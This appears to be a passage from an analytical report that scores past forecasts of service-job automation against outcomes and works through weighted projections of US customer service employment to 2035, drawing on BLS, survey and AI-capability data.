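Some of the questions were much harder than others, so the table isn't a ranking of skill. An employer predicts something it controls, and BLS extends a long series of job counts, while AI researchers have to guess when someone will build a machine that doesn't exist yet.

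Atalay ran a fairer test by comparing methods on the same 100 groups of occupations between 2010 and 2019. The BLS projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation in growth, Frey and Osborne's automation scores for 18.5 percent, and an index of how easily jobs could move abroad for 6.5 percent. The BLS projections and Frey and Osborne's scores together accounted for 33.9 percent, so the scores explained some of the variation that the projections missed.

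That seems to contradict Coelli and Borland, who found that the Frey and Osborne scores added nothing to an older classification of routine jobs. But the two tests added the scores to different baselines. Frey and Osborne's scores closely track how routine a job is (a correlation of 0.79), while the BLS projections track it only loosely. BLS may have given too little weight to routineness, in which case the older classification might have improved its projections just as much. Atalay's percentages also make all the measures look better, since they all predicted less well for single occupations than for groups.

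### People who build or sell the technology

In these cases, the people closest to a technology mostly expected too much of it, too soon, when they forecast adoption and jobs. Of the analysts' ten forecasts that could be scored, nine overestimated automation or underestimated jobs. The head of Tata Consultancy Services made the same mistake in thinking that call centres might hardly be needed within a year.

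Coelli and Borland suggest two reasons why technologists might lean this way. Technologists may overrate the effect of their own work, as experts in other fields do, including surgeons with their treatments. Training in subjects such as physics, where causes are clear-cut, may also prepare them poorly for forecasting events with messier causes.

The evidence is much weaker for forecasts of what machines can do. In 2022, AI researchers expected machines to gain several language skills later than they did, and the experts in Walsh's survey were more cautious than the lay readers. Having something to sell can't fully explain the errors either, because Leontief and Duchin had nothing to sell and still expected clerical work to shrink faster than it did. Like the vendors, they studied the machines closely but gave little account of demand.

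### Statisticians and the size of change

BLS staff have long suspected that their projections are too conservative. Veneri (1997) reviewed the 1984–95 projections, attributed some of the worst misses to conservative growth rates, and noted that earlier reviews had found the same. Alpert and Auyer (2003) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, and traced most of the error to staffing ratios, the part of the method where technology matters most.

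The projected direction of change was still useful. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, ranked 338 occupations by projected and actual growth. Of the 67 with the lowest growth projected by BLS, 30 finished in the bottom fifth for actual growth, more than twice as many as expected by chance, but ten finished in the top two-fifths.

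"Right direction, too small" is a poor general rule, however. Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives projected and actual employment growth between 2008 and 2018 for 26 occupations that writers on automation had named. BLS got the direction right for 16 of them, but projected too small a change for eight of those and too large a change for the other eight.

BLS expected six of the 26 jobs to shrink. Three of them (telemarketers, journalists and computer programmers) shrank far more than projected, one shrank less than projected, and two grew. The rule looks better when tested only on the five jobs that shrank by more than a fifth, because BLS was too optimistic about all five. But that test is less fair, because any cautious forecaster will underestimate the largest declines, and readers have only the forecast to go on at the time.

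Atalay's results are consistent with this. Where BLS expected one group of occupations to outgrow another by 10 percentage points, the actual gap averaged about 9 points in the 2000s and 11 in the 2010s. The changes BLS predicted were therefore about as large as it expected. Heppner found that BLS understated the total change by a factor of two to three, so that error must come mostly from changes BLS didn't foresee at all.

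BLS has also overestimated automation. It projected that jobs for operators, fabricators and labourers, mostly factory workers, would grow by 1.1 percent between 1988 and 2000, but they grew by 13.6 percent. Alpert and Auyer attributed the error mainly to such an overestimate. The evidence for the bias towards small changes is strongest for service jobs already in steep decline, and even there it comes from only a handful of occupations.

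### Sceptics

Hunt and Hunt are almost the only example of sceptics being right for a decade and then missing the decline. They were probably right about clerical jobs until the mid-1990s and wrong by 2022. Handel might become a second example, because he doubted in 2022 that job losses were accelerating and customer service jobs have shrunk since then. But his argument was about employment in general.

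There is good reason to expect this pattern, because growing demand can hide automation for years, but it isn't inevitable. People who doubted that self-driving trucks would soon replace drivers were still right after more than a decade. One completed case from one country isn't enough to establish a rule.

### Narrow and broad jobs

A typist or a telephone operator does one main thing, so it ought to be easier to foresee what a machine will do to the job. Customer service representatives and secretaries do many things. The 1988–2000 projections seem at first to bear this out:

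| Occupation | Growth, projected | Growth, actual | Error in the 2000 level | Error if BLS had known industry employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory-assistance operators | −20.6% | −20.4% | 0.2% | 23.6% |
| File clerks | +10.2% | +10.2% | 0.0% | 12.1% |
| Bank tellers | +4.6% | +6.2% | 1.6% | 18.3% |
| Data entry keyers | −5.6% | +4.2% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | +0.9% | −5.6% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
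| General office clerks | +18.1% | +26.7% | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The first three projections are almost perfect, and all three are for fairly narrow jobs. The last column spoils the story. To find where the errors came from, Alpert and Auyer recalculated each projection with the true employment of every industry but BLS's own staffing ratios. The error for tellers would then have been 18.3 percent. BLS had misjudged both how many people the industries would employ and what share of them would be tellers, and the two mistakes happened to cancel. (The six jobs are also among the agency's better projections, so they flatter it.)

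Stekler and Thomas found an average error of 45.2 percent across all 338 occupations, but 15.0 percent when they gave large occupations more weight, so the worst misses were in small occupations. Small occupations are often, though not always, narrow ones. They are also more volatile. In Handel's figures for 1999–2018, 13.1 percent of jobs in small occupations were in occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade, compared with 4.9 percent of jobs in large ones.

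Forecasts for the telephone jobs follow the same pattern, with a far bigger percentage error for telemarketers than for customer service representatives. Many writers were right that telemarketing jobs would decline, but for the wrong reason. They expected machines to take over the work, while BLS researchers attributed most of the decline to caller ID and "do not call" registries, which let people refuse sales calls.

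The evidence on job numbers, then, goes against the idea that narrow jobs are easier to forecast. The idea may hold for the eventual direction of employment, since typists, operators and telemarketers all declined steeply. But those are only three occupations, and BLS projected growth for each of them at some point.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Service jobs are a small part of what people have tried to forecast, so studies of forecasts about other technologies are a useful check. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, which suggests that experts are better at predicting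 whether something will happen than when.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes how that study scored dates. A forecast passed if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Under this rule, Simon would have had until 1991 and Kurzweil until 2012, and both would still have failed. The AI researchers' longer estimate for phone banking, 8.2 years from 2016, would pass if machines could do the job by about the end of 2026.

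Service forecasts were also least reliable when they gave distant dates. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasters put events too late as often as too early, while nearly all the service forecasts that people still quote gave dates that were too early. These may be a different kind of forecast, or people may have kept repeating only the more exciting ones.

Computing looks comparatively predictable in these studies. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright used a panel of eight experts, according to the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2017). Kott and Perconti report that the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but that about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct.

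In their own study, Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s publications on future warfare. Ten senior US Army technologists gave 637 ratings of whether the forecasts had come true. Overall accuracy was high, and here too it was clearly higher for systems that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons.

The standard was generous, though. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested it, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. AT&T's speech recogniser would have passed easily in 1992, regardless of how many operators it replaced. These results are therefore evidence about forecasts of capability, not jobs, and on capability they fit the service record reasonably well.

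Fewer studies have checked forecasts of adoption. Kott and Perconti cite work by Halal in which experts predicted the year when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. Forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is far better than the analysts did on customer service, but the check apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30 percent.

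Incentives might explain some of the difference between forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most long-range exercises had no plan to check the results, stated no probabilities and offered no simple rule for comparison. BLS, which checks its projections, has a better record than the analyst firms, which rarely check theirs. But BLS also has better data and nothing to sell, so nobody can say how much the checking contributed.

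The best-known research on expert judgement doesn't settle which forecasters of service automation did better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. Their accuracy declined towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead, though Open Philanthropy found the drop smaller than people often suggest. Most questions in his later forecasting project covered only the next one to six months, so its results are little help in judging a ten-year job projection.

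### Objections to the comparison

People remember famous failed forecasts better than dull accurate ones. Even Atalay's careful article opens with an economist who declared share prices permanently high days before the 1929 crash and a Google founder who in 2012 promised self-driving cars within five years. Scoring complete sets of forecasts, such as a whole round of BLS projections or all 100 items on Kahn and Wiener's list, avoids this bias. No complete set exists for industry analysts, employers or sceptics, so the verdict on analysts is less secure than nine errors out of ten would suggest.

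Defenders of at-risk estimates say these were never forecasts. That is fair for the headline totals, so the comparison here covers only whether high-risk jobs did worse than others.

A forecast can also change its own outcome. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. Vanston has a commercial interest in this argument, which can excuse any failed forecast. In services, the effect could go either way. A warning might keep students out of call-centre work, or a confident prediction might persuade managers to leave posts empty until the machines arrive. No one has measured how large these effects are.

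The most serious objection is that the cases overlap. The five BLS rounds amount to perhaps two independent tests, because the first three all include the recession of 2007–09 and the last two both include the pandemic. The analysts' 15 forecasts come from four firms, and all but one date from 2015 or later. Nearly every job count is American. Almost all the forecasts whose target dates have passed concern telephone menus, office computers and scripted chatbots, so the finding that automation arrives later than its promoters expect rests mainly on technology much less capable than what is now on sale.

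## How to weigh a current projection

The past record can improve a new projection, but the reader first has to work out what the projection claims and which old forecasts it resembles. Seven steps cover this:

1. Classify the claim as a capability forecast, an adoption forecast, an at-risk estimate, an employer's plan or an employment projection.
2. Restate it as a number of jobs, in a named place, at a named date. If this takes guesswork, write down the guesses, because they may matter more than the forecast.
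3. Ask what the source gains if people believe it. An interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for a second opinion from someone who doesn't share it.
4. Start from the recent trend and the official projection. A bolder claim then has to supply a reason for moving away from them.
5. Correct for the usual error of that kind of forecaster. For an employer's plan, that means expecting smaller or later cuts.
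6. Widen the range, using the large past errors as well as the typical ones.
7. Name the observation that would change the answer, and when it will be available.

### Projections now in circulation

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey of economists, but it gives no number of jobs for any occupation. It covered 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each person saw 10 of 43 occupational groups, ranked them by expected change in US employment between 2025 and 2030, and marked which would grow and which would shrink. The economists ranked general and keyboard clerks and other clerical support workers near the bottom, along with assemblers and machine operators.

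Each group's published score is the share of economists who expected it to grow. If all of them expected a group to lose 1 percent of its jobs, its score would be zero, so a low score isn't evidence of a large fall. The scores are also imprecise because only about 16 economists rated each group on average, which gives a score of 25 percent a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The survey supports a forecast that clerical jobs will shrink by 2030, but not an estimate of how much.

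On average, the economists also gave a 39 percent chance to slow AI progress by 2030, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses customer service agents and clerical workers. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5 percent, or 6 percent if progress was rapid.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* used a survey of employers to estimate that economic, social and technological trends would displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million. The employers linked only 9 million of the lost jobs to AI and information processing, and they expected the same technologies to create 11 million. Quoting the 92 million as a forecast of jobs lost to AI therefore overstates those losses about tenfold.

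Customer service workers were among the 15 kinds of worker expected to lose the most jobs, but not among the 15 with the steepest expected percentage falls, which included data entry clerks, bank tellers and telemarketers. BLS expects a similar pattern in the United States by 2035, with jobs falling by 5.3 percent for customer service representatives, 13 percent for tellers, 26 percent for data entry keyers and 34 percent for typists. TechInformed points out that BLS also expects other staff to take over typists' work, so AI isn't the only reason for the falls.

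The Forum's method probably exaggerates changes in individual jobs. It surveyed 1,043 employers, mostly large ones, and asked each to name up to five main roles that would grow, five that would shrink and five that would stay stable. For each role, it averaged the answers only from employers that had named it. For example, 100 employers might have equal numbers of service staff. Twenty expect to cut those staff by 30 percent, ten call the role stable, and 70 don't name it because they have no particular plans for it. The average among the 30 that named the role is a fall of 20 percent, but across all 100 it could be only 6 percent. The Forum also applied its percentages to worldwide counts of employees, including people at small firms, which it had not set out to survey.

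The employers answered the survey between May and September 2024, before AI service agents became much more capable. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) published four scenarios for AI and jobs in 2030. Scenarios can help a company plan, but nobody can score their accuracy unless someone attaches probabilities to them.

The heads of AI companies have made the most dramatic claims. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Because he said "could", this is closer to an at-risk estimate than a projection. The unemployment figure is easier to test than the jobs figure, because there is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs. In a US labour force of about 167 million, it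 means 17 million to 33 million people out of work by May 2030, compared with about 8 million at the economists' 5 percent.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, was less tentative. He predicted that the number of white-collar workers would drop within two to five years, even if AI stopped improving (Fortune, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the economists' forecast that business and analytical jobs would rise from 20.4 to 21.0 percent of the labour force by 2030. But Douglas did not say how large the drop would be, so even a very small one would make his prediction correct.

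A company that sells AI gains when customers and investors believe AI can replace staff, although warning of job losses also invites regulation. Amodei had changed his message by May 2026, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). McCrory's argument doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030, or show that service jobs are safe. Unemployment can stay low while one occupation shrinks if its workers find other jobs.

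Forrester expects AI to eliminate 49 percent of customer service jobs by 2030, according to Nicastro in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*. Applied to the US count for 2025, that would leave 1.36 million jobs and require a fall of 12.6 percent a year. A contributor to the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, noted that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete. Forrester is therefore forecasting that customer service will shrink about as fast as film processing did. Forrester's own *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place" and that many contact centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. Given how far Forrester's earlier job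 forecasts overshot, the 49 percent is better treated as an extreme case than as a starting point.

Metaculus forecasters are a useful comparison because they give full ranges and don't sell service software. On 5 December 2026, their median forecast was for US employment to be 2.2 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025, whereas BLS projects a rise of 3.5 percent. If AI's benchmark scores stagnate, they expect a rise of 0.7 percent, so further AI progress accounts for only about half of their disagreement with BLS. They have no forecast for customer service representatives. For people who sell services, one of the closer occupations, their median forecast is a fall of 8.8 percent by 2035, and the middle half of the combined forecast runs from a fall of 27 percent to a rise of 3 percent.

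### Customer service representatives to 2035

BLS counted 2,666,000 customer service representatives in the United States in 2025 and projects 2,524,100 in 2035, a fall of 5.3 percent. This is already a projection of employment for a specific place and date, and BLS has nothing to sell, so the remaining steps are to check the projection against the trend, correct it and find a sensible range.

Heppner found that BLS had understated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Multiplying the projected fall by those factors gives a fall of 11 to 16 percent. This assumes the factors apply here, although they describe all jobs together and BLS has often got individual occupations wrong in other ways. The assumption has some support, because BLS foresaw only about 30 percent of the fall in office and administrative support's share of jobs between 2014 and 2024.

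It is more consistent to apply the factor to the occupation's share of employment, since that is what it describes. BLS expects the share to fall by 0.133 percentage points, from 1.566 to 1.433 percent. If the fall is twice as large, the number of jobs in 2035 will be

(1.566 − 2 × 0.133) percent × 176.2 million = 2.29 million,

or 14 percent fewer than in 2025. Tripling the fall gives 23 percent fewer. The calculations below use 14 percent, which also lies within the simpler range of 11 to 16.

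The employer survey provides the recent trend. The occupation lost 4.8 percent of its jobs in the year to May 2025. The year before, it had lost 4.6 percent, falling from 2,858,710 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* to 2,725,930 in May 2024, a count that *Customer Service Representatives salary* reproduces. Two similar years are better evidence than one, though the survey pools three years of answers, so the two figures partly overlap. If jobs keep falling by 4.8 percent a year from the 2025 count, there will be

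2,666,000 × 0.952⁵ = 2.08 million in 2030, and
2,666,000 × 0.952¹⁰ = 1.63 million in 2035.

It isn't clear that AI is behind this trend. The 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI lost only 0.2 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025, or 1.6 percent without medical secretaries, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Customer service was therefore doing much worse than exposed jobs in general. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the deterioration began before language models were widely used. If other causes explain part of the fall in customer service jobs, it might slow as they fade, but it might also speed up if most of AI's effect is still to come.

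| Path | Jobs in 2030 | Jobs in 2035 | Change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS projection as published | 2.59 million | 2.52 million | −5% |
| BLS projection, corrected | 2.47 million | 2.29 million | −14% |
| Latest yearly fall continues | 2.08 million | 1.63 million | −39% |

BLS gives no figure for 2030, so the first two rows assume a steady rate of decline.

To combine the paths, give each one a weight for how much you trust it, then take the weighted average. A reasonable start is 25 percent for the published projection, 50 percent for the corrected one and 25 percent for the trend:

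0.25 × (−5.3) + 0.50 × (−14.1) + 0.25 × (−38.9) = −18 percent.

The corrected projection gets the most weight because BLS has underestimated the decline of office work as a whole and, since 2019, of this occupation. The published projection and the trend get smaller, equal weights. BLS projections have been more accurate than short trends on average, but the trend was more accurate for telemarketers and ticket agents.

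These weights are a judgement, and other people will choose differently:

| Weights: published, corrected, trend | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 | Jobs in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 10 | −6% | −12% | 2.34 million |
| 25, 50, 25 | −10% | −18% | 2.18 million |
| 10, 30, 60 | −16% | −28% | 1.92 million |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the published projection to the trend lowers the 2035 estimate by about 90,000 jobs. The choice of weights affects the estimate far more than whether the BLS projection is corrected by a factor of 2 or 2.5.

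A single average also doesn't show how wrong it could be, but BLS's past errors on service jobs give a rough idea of the range. If its new projection is too low by as much as its 2008–18 projection for the same occupation was, there will be 2.83 million representatives in 2035, 6 percent more than in 2025. An error like the one for ticket agents would mean 1.86 million, and one like the error for telemarketers would mean 1.39 million, 48 percent fewer than in 2025. Three errors can't give a probability, but they suggest that the range should run at least from a 6 percent rise to a 48 percent fall.

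A range this wide is a problem for a company planning a call centre for ten years. It matters less to someone who needs a job next year, because so many people leave this work. BLS projected about 341,700 openings a year between 2024 and 2034, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes its data. That figure already allows for a slow decline in employment. A fall of 4.8 percent would remove about 128,000 jobs in the first year and leave roughly 230,000 openings.

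### Do the past cases still apply?

The correction and the range both assume that BLS will keep making the kinds of mistakes it made before. The argument for this is that the factors that kept jobs from changing with the technology are mostly separate from the technology itself. A better model doesn't replace an old billing system or remove customers' reluctance. Companies may still gain more customers, and managers and vendors still have reasons to announce more than they achieve.

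Many economists reason the same way. When Karger and colleagues asked why powerful AI might raise growth only modestly, the economists' most common answer was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. Their ranking of occupations hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress, but there were so few answers for each group that only a large change would have been visible.

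The earlier machines, however, could not hold an open conversation. AT&T's recogniser and the scripted chatbots passed any unexpected request to a person, so people kept a large part of the job no matter how widely companies installed them. A language-model agent can attempt almost any request, so the work left for people depends on how often it fails, and that rate can change quickly.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and customer service requires a much higher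 success rate than half, so the figures don't directly show how many calls AI could handle. But they do suggest that the economists' survey is becoming outdated. In its "slow" scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Models had roughly reached that length of task four years early, though the scenario also requires them to be as cheap and reliable as people.

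The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The price of customer service won't fall nearly as fast. If running the model accounts for 30 cents of Fin's $0.99 per outcome, a 13-fold drop would lower the price only to about 71 cents, because the vendor's other costs and profit would stay the same. The vendor could instead keep spending 30 cents and run a much better model, which might do more to reduce the need for human agents.

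Amodei has a broader reason for doubting history as a guide. According to Fortune, he warned in January 2026 that AI acts as a general substitute for human labour. Such a substitute could also take the kinds of clerical and service jobs that made up for the loss of telephone operators' work. This matters much more for a forecast of unemployment than for a forecast of employment in one occupation.

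Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about long-run outcomes mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how soon it would arrive. Faster progress therefore doesn't settle the argument, since two people can accept every figure from METR and still expect very different numbers of service jobs.

A reader who thinks the old record applies can keep the weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent, which give an 18 percent fall in jobs by 2035. A fourth path is needed if the reader thinks the record does not apply, because the decline doesn't accelerate in any of the first three. If the yearly fall doubled to 9.6 percent, there would be 1.61 million jobs in 2030 and 970,000 in 2035, a loss of 64 percent over the decade. Weights of 5 percent for the published projection, 15 for the corrected one, 40 for the trend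 and 40 for the faster fall give a loss of 43 percent by 2035. The range should also include the 64 percent loss.

Giving the two views equal odds, which seems about right for now, produces a fall of 31 percent, to about 1.85 million jobs. Machines can clearly do far more than in the past, but Gartner found in early 2026 that customers' use of company chatbots had barely changed since 2022. The 31 percent fall is steeper than the first forecasts on Metaculus, which had the occupations most exposed to AI shrinking by 17.2 percent by 2035. Customer service jobs were already declining faster than most exposed jobs, which justifies some of the difference, but a reader who trusts the Metaculus forecasters should give the BLS view more weight.

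### What would change the answer

The next employer survey, for May 2026, should appear in spring 2027. If the latest decline continues at the same pace, the count would be about 2.47 million. At BLS's projected pace, it would be about 2.58 million. Because the survey pools data from different periods, a sudden acceleration in the decline would show only in part.

BLS's projections data for 2027, which should appear in 2028, will separate the paths better. The published projection implies 2.64 million jobs that year, the corrected one 2.59 million, the trend 2.42 million and the faster fall 2.18 million. Each path's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the observed count if that path is right, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100 percent. With equal odds on the two views, the weights before the count are 15, 32.5, 32.5 and 20 percent. The table assumes that a count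 close to a path's figure is four times as likely if that path is right. The two BLS paths are too close to tell apart, so they share the first row.

| Count for 2027 | Paths it supports | New forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.6 million | BLS, published or corrected | −19% |
| About 2.4 million | Latest fall continues | −35% |
| About 2.2 million | Yearly fall doubles | −43% |

If worldwide call-centre employment had recovered by then, a low US count would more likely be due to offshoring than to AI. The forecast for American jobs could then be right even though the forecast about AI was wrong.
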